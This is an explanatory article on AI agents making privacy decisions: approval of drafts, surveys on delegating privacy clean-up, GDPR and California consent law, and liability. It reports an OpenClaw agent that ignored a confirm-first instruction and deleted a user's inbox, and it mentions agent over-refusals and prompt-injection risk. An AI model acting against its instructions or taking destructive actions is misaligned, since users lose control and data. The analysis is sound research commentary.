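Human review is weak, so an approval click doesn't prove that a disclosure was acceptable. But the click is still worth keeping while agents leak this often. In the draft study, about 60% of the people who rated something harmful kept their own reply, for whatever reason. If review worked equally well in practice, it would stop about 60 of every 100 harmful drafts that would otherwise go out. The figure is probably lower for users who have no reply of their own to send instead.

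Better approval requests would name the specific private information being shared and its recipient. In Zhang, Guo and Li's study, 15.3% of participants raised privacy concerns about the agent before they saw its draft and the list of leaked items, and 36.7% did afterwards. The study did not let them choose again, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds. Such warnings also depend on software finding the leak. Even the researchers' list was incomplete, since 64 participants marked other details in the drafts as harmful.

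According to research that Zhang, Guo and Li cite, Operator completes a considerably smaller share of its tasks because it stops to ask whenever it detects a possible privacy risk. This is a reason to keep irrelevant data away from the agent and save questions for cases the software can't settle.

Approvals are also a poor source of training data. An agent that learned from the 64 people who missed the leak would record that they were willing to share information they later rated as harmful. A system like ARIEL could repeat that mistake in later requests without asking again. Zhang, Guo and Li argue that agents should instead learn from what people choose once they know what a message reveals and to whom. Each answer would take more of the user's time, but the agent would learn fewer mistakes.

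## Two 2026 surveys of what people would hand over

Approving a draft protects only information that hasn't been shared yet, and much of what people regret sharing is already online in old posts, saved addresses and forgotten accounts. *From Fragmentation to Integration*, by Eryue Xu and Tianshi Li, compared nine ideas for AI privacy assistants. The three that people ranked highest all dealt mainly with information they had already shared. A larger survey, run from April to July 2026, measured how much of various everyday tasks people would want an AI to do.

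### Nine privacy assistants

Xu and Li first interviewed 12 adults in the United States who worried about what they had entered into apps. The interviewees opened the eight apps that concerned them most and looked through what they had shared. One found all her previous addresses, including some she had forgotten. She also said that someone from a dating app could search her name and find her account on Strava, a fitness app that showed her full name and location.

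The interviews revealed nine problems that people mostly handled by hand, for example by deleting old posts. Xu and Li turned these into nine assistant concepts, which work either before or after the user shares something. Some concepts only advise the user, some act but need the user to confirm key decisions, and some act alone.

The researchers then surveyed 116 people in the United States. Each person saw three randomly chosen concepts as short illustrated stories, rated how effective they were, and ranked the three. This is the overall ranking:

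| Rank | Concept | What it does | When | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital Identity Manager | finds public account details and suggests how to be harder to trace | after sharing | assistant, with confirmation |
| 2 | Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent | adjusts past posts when the user's preferences change | after | assistant alone |
| 3 | History Sweeper | deletes past entries at set times | after | assistant alone |
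| 4 | Post Central Manager | sends each post to the right people on the right platform | before | assistant alone |
| 5 | Summary Bot | summarizes what the user has shared across apps | after | user |
| 6 | Contextual Strategy Bot | suggests privacy settings for each platform and audience | before | user |
| 7 | App Dictionary | explains an app's privacy risks in plain language | before | user |
| 8 | Auto Redactor | removes sensitive details from text and pictures | before | assistant, with confirmation |
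| 9 | Simulated Privacy Community | applies the likely preferences of other people in a post | before | assistant, with confirmation |

In the story for the Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent, Peter posted many pictures as a teenager and later became more cautious. The agent checks in with him periodically and monitors what he enters into his apps. When his preferences change, it reviews what he has already shared and adjusts it "to the extent possible". The check-ins address a weakness of systems like ARIEL, which can keep applying an old approval after the user has changed their mind.

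Peter still tells the agent what has changed, so it takes over less judgment than the researchers' label "fully autonomous" suggests. But it has to work out how his new preference applies to each old post. If he no longer wants party photos online, for example, the agent must decide whether a wedding counts as a party and what to do about a photo that a friend posted. Xu and Li do not specify how it would settle such cases.

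### Why clean-up ranked highest

To combine the individual rankings, Xu and Li used a Plackett–Luce model. It gives each concept *i* a worth *w*ᵢ and estimates the probability that people rank it above another concept *j*:

*P*(*i* above *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

The Digital Identity Manager had an 80% chance of beating the last-placed concept, and the next two concepts each had a 75% chance. If the last-placed concept has a worth of 1, the top three have worths of 4, 3 and 3. The Digital Identity Manager would then beat the Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent only 57% of the time (4/7). On average, only about ten people saw each pair of concepts, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

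The comments suggest why clean-up appealed to people. One participant called manual deletion "extremely tiresome". Another wanted a single app that could update their content on several platforms, and a third wanted old posts to reflect a new career or relationship. Existing privacy settings do little to help with any of this, so if people don't delegate a clean-up, it often doesn't get done.

People may have ranked the concepts partly by how much work the assistant would save them, and not only by timing. The three concepts that act alone came second, third and fourth, and one of them, the Post Central Manager, works before sharing. The Summary Bot, which works after sharing but leaves the user to act on what it finds, came fifth. The top-ranked concept is also partly preventive. It warns a user called Carl that his username appears elsewhere and suggests a new one, which he can accept or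 change.

The ranking question was about which technology would best address participants' privacy needs "in your smart home", although the stories were about phone apps. It also covered effectiveness rather than willingness to delegate, and someone can think an assistant would work well without wanting to give it access to their accounts.

### Confidence in the assistant

Some participants seemed to trust an assistant more than themselves. One thought it would "minimize human errors", and another liked that it would stop them from accidentally sharing a post with the wrong network. Both were describing the Post Central Manager, so their comments do not explain why clean-up ranked highest.

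In *Vision*, a talk about the study, Xu (2026) says participants "often" reported more confidence in AI-supported privacy management than in their own efforts. But the survey had no question comparing the two, so it can't show how common this view was. Other participants doubted the AI's accuracy. One worried that the App Dictionary would lose important words when it summarized a privacy policy.

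The researchers also told participants to assume that every concept was technically feasible, and each story ended with the problem solved. This makes sense for comparing early ideas, but it means participants were expressing confidence in an assistant that works.

### Whether the user can check a clean-up

Clean-up is probably easier to delegate than new disclosures. If the agent misses an old photo, the user is no worse off than before. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the user can take their time reviewing the agent's plan. Xu and Li add that users can verify the result when they are concerned about what other people see. Peter can open his profile and look for the photos, but he can't see what a company keeps on its servers.

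An experiment with a real agent supports the idea that people are more relaxed about work they can check. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 4.65 when it emailed a professor, but only 2.40 when it checked which version of an assignment to submit. The assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the file, so the student could check the answer before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues think the email stood out because it was irreversible and visible to someone else, though they acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways.

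By that reasoning, hiding a post is easier to delegate than deleting it. A careful agent would hide posts first and delete them only after giving the user a few weeks to object.

Deletion can go badly wrong even when the user has asked for a check. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she had first tried the agent on a small test list, but her full inbox was too large for it to keep following the same instructions. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", in which an agent condenses its record of a long session to save space and can lose an early instruction. A safeguard that the agent has to remember is therefore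 least reliable in a big clean-up, when the user needs it most.

The size of the job also makes it hard to check. If Peter had time to review thousands of the agent's choices, he could probably have done most of the work himself. If he instead checked 60 randomly chosen decisions and found no mistakes, he could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the decisions were wrong. That would be reassuring about party photos in general, but the sample could easily miss the one photo that might lose him a job.

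People can already delegate some privacy clean-up to commercial services, which ask data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) to remove their customers' records. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), 71 people used one of four such services for a month. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they found for each person. This figure may be too high because it relies on the services' own status reports and counts "not found" as a success.

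Twenty-five participants also reviewed the records. Only 41.1% were about the participants, 30.7% were about someone else, and participants could not classify the remaining 28.2%. Customers of another service, Incogni, could not check because it does not show them what the records contain. Data held by brokers is harder to clean up than a user's own posts, but the results show that a user can pay for a clean-up without knowing whether it removed the right person's data.

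### The access a clean-up needs

A removal service needs personal details to find someone's records. All ten services that He and colleagues compared require at least a full name, an email address and a city. One, EasyOptOuts, also requires a street address, year of birth, phone number and details of relatives. He and colleagues point out that the services could themselves become a privacy risk if they were breached or resold the data.

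An agent like Peter's would need far more. It would have to log in to his accounts, read years of posts, change or delete them, and remember his preferences. Withholding sensitive information from an agent is one of the better protections when it books a table or writes an email, but that can't work here because the agent has to find that information.

One survey participant worried that if someone hacked such an app, "all your important data is in one place." Xu and Li share this worry and add the risk of prompt injection, since a History Sweeper that cleans an inbox has to read messages from strangers. The researchers recommend narrow permissions, models that run on the user's own device, and a log of every action. Giving an agent temporary access to one app at a time would also limit the damage, but then Peter's agent could not monitor everything he enters.

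### Willingness to hand over tasks in nine areas of life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine domains of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per domain, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Two other questions measured privacy concern on a scale from 1 to 5, covering how worried people were about third parties getting their data and about the AI learning or inferring sensitive things about them. The table shows the average answers. The privacy figure for travel, communication and household tasks is a single average across all three, calculated from the overall mean of 2.85.

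| Domain | How much the AI should do (0–4) | Privacy concern (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | about 2.65 (combined) |
| Communication | 2.37 | about 2.65 (combined) |
| Learning | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Household | 2.09 | about 2.65 (combined) |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 3.32 |
| Professional work | 1.96 | 3.09 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 3.16 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 3.32 |

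People's privacy concerns only loosely match their willingness to hand tasks to an AI. People were equally worried about privacy in finance and mental health but wanted the AI to do much more in finance. They had few privacy worries about creative work but still wanted to do much of it themselves.

The domains are broad. "Communication", for example, includes translation and scheduling appointments as well as drafting messages, so a high average doesn't mean that people would let an agent tell their friends about their health. Willingness to hand over a task also differs from willingness to share data for it, since Wu's participants gave standing permission more often in health than in travel.

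### What predicted willingness

To see which factors went with greater willingness, Wheeler and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for each person having given several ratings. The part that matters here is:

*A* = 0.473*T* + 0.200*L* + 0.164*U* + 0.074*S* − 0.077*F* + 0.003*P* + …

- *A*: how much of the task the person wants the AI to do
- *T*: trust in the AI agent to do the task
- *L*: how much the person would want the AI to lead if it worked in a team with a human
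- *U*: whether the person has already used AI for this task (1 if yes, 0 if no)
- *S*: expected savings
- *F*: worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling
- *P*: privacy concern

The dots stand for everything else in the model, including the domain and the person's age, income and general attitude to AI. Suppose two people are alike in all these respects, but one trusts the agent "a lot" (4) and the other "a little" (2). The model predicts that the first person's rating of how much of the task the AI should do will be 0.95 points higher, which is slightly more than the gap between travel and mental health.

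Privacy concern made practically no difference. The predicted gap between people "not at all concerned" and those "extremely concerned" was only 0.01 points, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to +0.17. The estimate is fairly precise, so the sample was large enough to detect a large difference.

### What the privacy result means

This null result means that privacy concern does not help predict willingness among people who trust the agent equally, want it to lead to the same extent, and are alike on the other factors. Privacy concern may still have an effect, because someone who worries about their data may trust the agent less and therefore want it to do less. Trust would then be a mediator, a step through which one thing affects another. Ho (2025) explains in *Regression adjustment for causal inference* that researchers estimating a cause's effect should generally not adjust for mediators.

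An invented figure shows how much this could matter. Suppose each extra point of privacy concern lowers trust by 0.3 points. If the other coefficients reflect cause and effect, the total effect on willingness is:

0.003 + (−0.3 × 0.473) ≈ −0.14 points

That adds up to a difference of about 0.56 points between the least and most concerned people, which is larger than the gap between travel and professional work. The privacy coefficient in the regression would still be almost zero. Adjusting for desired AI leadership could hide even more of the effect, because wanting the AI to lead is very similar to wanting it to do the task.

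The trust coefficient needs similar caution. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* describes the "Table 2 fallacy", the mistake of treating every coefficient in one regression as a separate and comparable effect. Trust may make people want an AI to do a task, but wanting to be rid of the task may also lead them to say they trust the AI.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that privacy works partly through trust. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had 450 people use an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they did not want the others to know. The researchers randomly assigned some participants an agent that could see everything, and others an agent that could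 not see the items they had marked as private. Full access raised privacy concern and lowered trust and willingness to use the agent. Because assignment was random, the difference in access must have caused these changes. It's less certain that the concern caused the loss of trust, since participants reported both at the same time.

Wheeler and colleagues have data that could address the question more directly. They asked people who wanted the AI to do little or nothing to give their reasons, and two of the options were worry about how the AI would use their data and discomfort with sharing it. About a third of all ratings led to this question, but the paper does not report the answers. The paper also estimates one average effect for all domains, so privacy could matter in finance but not in travel without the regression showing it. The survey recruited only people who had used AI, so it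 left out anyone whose privacy concerns had kept them from using it.

The most important limitation for privacy assistants is that the survey covered handing over tasks, not privacy decisions. The travel booking scenario mentioned flights, hotels and the user's preferences, but not what data the agent would share or with whom. A person could want an AI to handle the whole booking except the decision to send a passport scan to a hotel. The null result doesn't show whether people would let software make that decision.

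### Keeping the final say

People more often wanted the AI to do a lot than to do everything, choosing "a lot" in 25.8% of ratings and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. Those who wanted at least a little automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. They asked it to carry out the task itself in 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, to help or collaborate in 66.2%, and to do both in 25.6%.

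Wheeler and colleagues see a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but people stay involved or keep the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to arrange appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned approval, review or some other form of final control, so the evidence that people want the final say is much weaker than the evidence that they want to share the work.

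The 8.8% is probably too low, because the question didn't ask about approval and people may not mention what they take for granted. In the OpenClaw experiment, 20 students were asked to have the agent draft and send the email, yet all of them named the lack of a confirmation step as its riskiest aspect. One wrote that the agent should have stopped for a review, even though the student had told it to send the message. Some people may realize how much they want the final say only when an agent acts without asking.

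This seems to conflict with the high ranking of clean-up assistants that act alone. The difference may be that people could do most of Wheeler's tasks themselves but can't manage years of old posts. Marky's participants similarly accepted automatic decisions when requests became too frequent. Even so, Carl approves each change to his username, and Peter tells his agent what he wants before it touches his photos.

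People can keep the final say without approving every message. In the group chat experiment, some participants had to approve each message before their agent sent it, while others had to approve only those that a second model flagged as potentially sensitive. The second group felt more in control and were better at identifying privacy leaks. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a single short session, so it is unclear whether people would stay as attentive after months of use. The second model can also miss sensitive information, in which case the agent sends the message without approval.

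## Whether software can consent for a person in law

An agent that sends a message without asking may be doing what its user wants, but the user has not necessarily given legal consent. Whether the software's decision counts as the user's own depends on where the user lives and on whether the software gave or refused consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict conditions for giving consent, while California has made it easier to send a refusal.

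Many disclosures need no consent. Under the GDPR, a controller (the organization that decides why and how to use personal data) needs one of six legal grounds, and consent is one. Another is that the controller needs the data to carry out a contract, which should cover a restaurant that uses a phone number to hold a table. If the restaurant also wants to send special offers, it will probably need consent.

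### Testing an automatic "yes"

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", and consent that fails any of these four conditions is invalid. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains the conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) and in a summary, *Consent under GDPR* (2026).

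Consent is "freely given" when the person can refuse it, or withdraw it later, without suffering for it. *Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) argues that consent without any user interaction cannot meet this condition. That seems too strict for someone who chose the agent and can switch it off. The condition is harder to meet if a developer offers the agent only to people who accept automatic sharing, or if an employer requires staff to use it. The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer.

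Consent is specific if the person can agree to each purpose separately. In one of the EDPB's examples, a cable TV network has consent to use viewing habits for film suggestions and must ask again before letting other companies use them for advertising. An agent can easily accept one purpose and decline another, perhaps more reliably than a tired person. But the user's instruction to the agent must also cover any purpose the agent accepts.

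For consent to be informed, the person must know at least who the controller is, what data it wants and why, and that they can withdraw consent. If several controllers will rely on the same consent, the request must name them all. An agent can read this information in a moment, but its user may never see it. The GDPR's definition of consent leaves open whether a user can count as informed when only their agent has read the information.

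Consent is unambiguous only if the person makes a statement or takes a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A company may be unable to tell an agent's click on "I agree" from a person's. However, the EDPB expects the person to take a deliberate action to consent to "the particular processing", and the user's only deliberate action may have been to switch on the agent weeks earlier.

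Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. If the agent agreed without any effort from the user, withdrawal should take almost none. An agent could make withdrawal easy by keeping a log of every consent it has given, with a button to cancel each one. Without a log, the user may not know there is anything to withdraw.

Better prediction would not fix the main problems. Even a model that always predicted the user's answer correctly would still be accepting requests the user had not seen.

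### Permissions, preferences, consent and refusal

Much research on privacy assistants treats every decision as a choice between allowing and denying. Morel and Fischer-Hübner separate four kinds of decision because the law treats them differently. The table shows what they think happens when software makes each kind on its own.

| Decision | What it does | If software decides alone |
|---|---|---|
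| Permission | changes a technical setting, such as an app's access to location | revoking access can protect the user, but granting it may expose data without consent |
| Preference | expresses a wish that may not bind the recipient | generally allowed, but loosening a preference may conflict with the duty to protect privacy by default |
| Consent | gives the controller a legal ground for using data | very doubtful under the GDPR |
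| Refusal | declines or withdraws consent, or objects to a use | can be lawful |

If Wu's model, for example, correctly predicts that a user would let an app have their passport number, the agent has a good reason to send the number, but the app's owner may still lack a legal ground for using it.

Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that partly automated decisions are the most promising, because the software recommends or prepares an answer and the user still acts. They reject a compromise that Colnago and colleagues suggested, in which an assistant agrees to a request but delays sharing the data so that the user can object. Under the GDPR, a user's silence does not count as consent.

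The paper is a short academic analysis from 2023, not a court ruling, and it mostly discusses cookie tools and phone permissions. But its objection to automated consent is based on the GDPR's wording, so the objection also applies to newer agents.

### Why an automatic refusal is easier

A refusal does not have to meet the conditions for valid consent. Where a controller needs consent, it may not use the data until it gets a yes, so software that answers no does not change the legal position. The GDPR also expressly lets people exercise their right to object "by automated means using technical specifications". This right covers, for example, direct marketing and uses of data that a company justifies by its legitimate interests.

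Firefox's tool for handling cookie banners has two modes. One rejects all cookies where it can and otherwise does not consent. The other accepts them if it finds no way to refuse. Morel and Fischer-Hübner consider that acceptance invalid, although the user may have chosen the mode deliberately.

An agent built around this asymmetry would refuse consent on its own but ask the user before giving it. That is legally safer but not always better for the user, since a needless refusal can make someone lose an appointment. A refusal also doesn't stop a company from using data on another legal ground, unless the user has a right to object to that use.

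### Global Privacy Control and California's browser law

Global Privacy Control is an automated refusal that already has legal force in California. Once a user turns it on, the browser sends each website a signal not to sell or share the user's personal information.

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses it covers to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out request and stop selling or sharing that person's data. "Sharing" here means only passing on data for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses' sites and services. The signal does not stop a shop from collecting an address or using it to deliver an order.

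Websites already had this duty, but browser makers did not have to offer the signal, according to BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025). A second law, AB 566, requires browsers for both computers and phones to include an easy-to-find setting for sending the signal, starting January 1, 2027. The law completed its passage on October 8, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB566* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) says that people without a signal have to opt out on one website after another, which can be exhausting.

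An earlier signal, Do Not Track, also let people state a choice once in their browser, but it was largely ineffective. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes this to the lack of a means of enforcement. Even if an agent's refusal accurately reflects a person's wishes, it will have the same problem wherever recipients are free to ignore it.

California's approach works because businesses there can generally sell or share an adult's data until the person objects. The GDPR often requires consent first, so software that helps people say no is less useful there. Morel and Fischer-Hübner note that Global Privacy Control can't serve as consent under the GDPR because it is an opt-out.

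Global Privacy Control also does much less than a personalized agent. The browser repeats one choice the user has made, much like a standing refusal, and doesn't predict what the user wants from each site.

### The European Commission's proposal

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. One part, Article 88b, would have required websites to accept automated, machine-readable indications of people's choices once technical standards were available. People could have used these to give consent as well as decline it, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*.

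The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the proposal. In a joint opinion, they strongly backed the aim of reducing consent fatigue and said that technical means could help people make their choices effective (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

In IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b*, advertising trade groups argue that moving the choice away from the service "strips away context" and the chance to explain that advertising pays for free content. They have a financial interest in people agreeing, but their point about context is fair, because a person may trust one website and not another. The privacy group noyb replies that the signal would still have let people consent to specific websites and purposes, according to CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners*.

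The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft on June 18, 2026. In September, MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026) reported that 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics had asked legislators to keep it. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) adds that they wanted signals to be binding for each controller and each purpose.

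The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 without Article 88b. Websites would instead have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again, and cookies would need no consent for six purposes, including measuring some advertisements. None of this is law, and Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament's position is due in February. Parliament could still try to restore Article 88b.

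The article would let software deliver a person's choice to a website. Letting software work out what that choice would be is a different matter, so even if the article succeeds, it would not clearly settle the question for AI agents.

### A new clinic with a new purpose

Suppose a user tells an agent to "share health data with clinics" while arranging physiotherapy. Months later, the agent books a skin examination at a clinic the user has never visited. On its form, the clinic asks for a list of medicines so the doctor can treat the user safely. The form also has a box for agreeing that the clinic may use the list to develop a commercial app. The user's instruction, read literally, covers both requests.

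The clinic may not need consent to use the list for treatment, because the GDPR has other exemptions for health data. It would probably need explicit consent to use the list for the app, and that requires an express statement from the patient. The EDPB accepts statements such as a completed online form, an email or a clear yes on the phone.

The instruction can reasonably be seen as the user's own act, because the user wrote it deliberately and the agent only carried it out, as an assistant might fill in a form for an employer. The GDPR does not require a signature, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that written statements can take many forms. The board also mentions browser settings as a possible way to obtain consent, if they meet the usual conditions. It acknowledges that people stop reading consent requests when they get too many, so an instruction written calmly may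 be closer to what they want than their answers to those requests.

However, the instruction names neither the clinic nor the app. When the user wrote it, the clinic had told them nothing about its plans, so they could not have made an informed choice about those plans. The cable TV example supports the same conclusion, since even a company that already has a person's consent must ask again before relying on consent for a new purpose, and this clinic has never had the user's consent for anything.

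The second argument is stronger under the current rules, especially for health data. The agent can send the list for treatment, leave the box for the app empty and ask the user about it. If the agent names the clinic, the medicines and the app in its request, a click from the user could meet the GDPR's conditions. Morel and Fischer-Hübner call this dynamic consent, because the request comes when the new use arises.

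A narrower instruction would have a better chance of counting as consent. If the user had read the clinic's request and written "let this clinic use my list of medicines to develop its app", the agent would only be passing on a decision the user had already made. But the rules people write in their own words are seldom that precise, and no one can write one for a clinic they haven't heard of. Consent that the agent predicts from past decisions is weaker still, because the user has given no instruction about the request.

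### Who answers for a wrong disclosure

If the agent ticks the box anyway, the clinic is the first to face a legal problem. The EDPB requires controllers to show that they obtained valid consent, and a clinic that relies on invalid consent may be breaking the law. Yet the clinic may be unable to tell that an agent filled in the form. A cautious clinic could ask for proof that a person agreed, but the user would then face more prompts.

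The agent's developer may also be responsible. A developer that decides why and how the agent uses personal data is itself a controller and must design the product to protect privacy. Controller status is harder to establish if the software runs entirely on the user's phone and the developer never receives the data. The user's contract with the developer may also matter, particularly if the agent ignored an instruction.

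The user may have to live with the consequences even if someone else is legally at fault, since the clinic can delete the list but can't make its staff forget it. If the list belongs to the user's mother, the user's consent doesn't help, because the GDPR defines consent as agreement to the use of data about oneself.

California has settled one small part of this question. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, a browser maker that offers the opt-out signal is not liable if a business that receives the signal breaks the law. The protection doesn't address software that sends the wrong choice. It may not cover AI agents either, because the law defines a browser as an application that consumers use "to locate, access, and navigate internet websites". That could describe a browser with a built-in agent, but it fits less well if the agent contacts other companies' software directly and the user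 never visits a website.

If the agent needlessly refuses to tell a clinic which medicines the user takes, and the clinic cancels the appointment, no one has misused any data, so consent rules do little to help the user. Any claim against the developer would probably have to rest on contract or consumer law.
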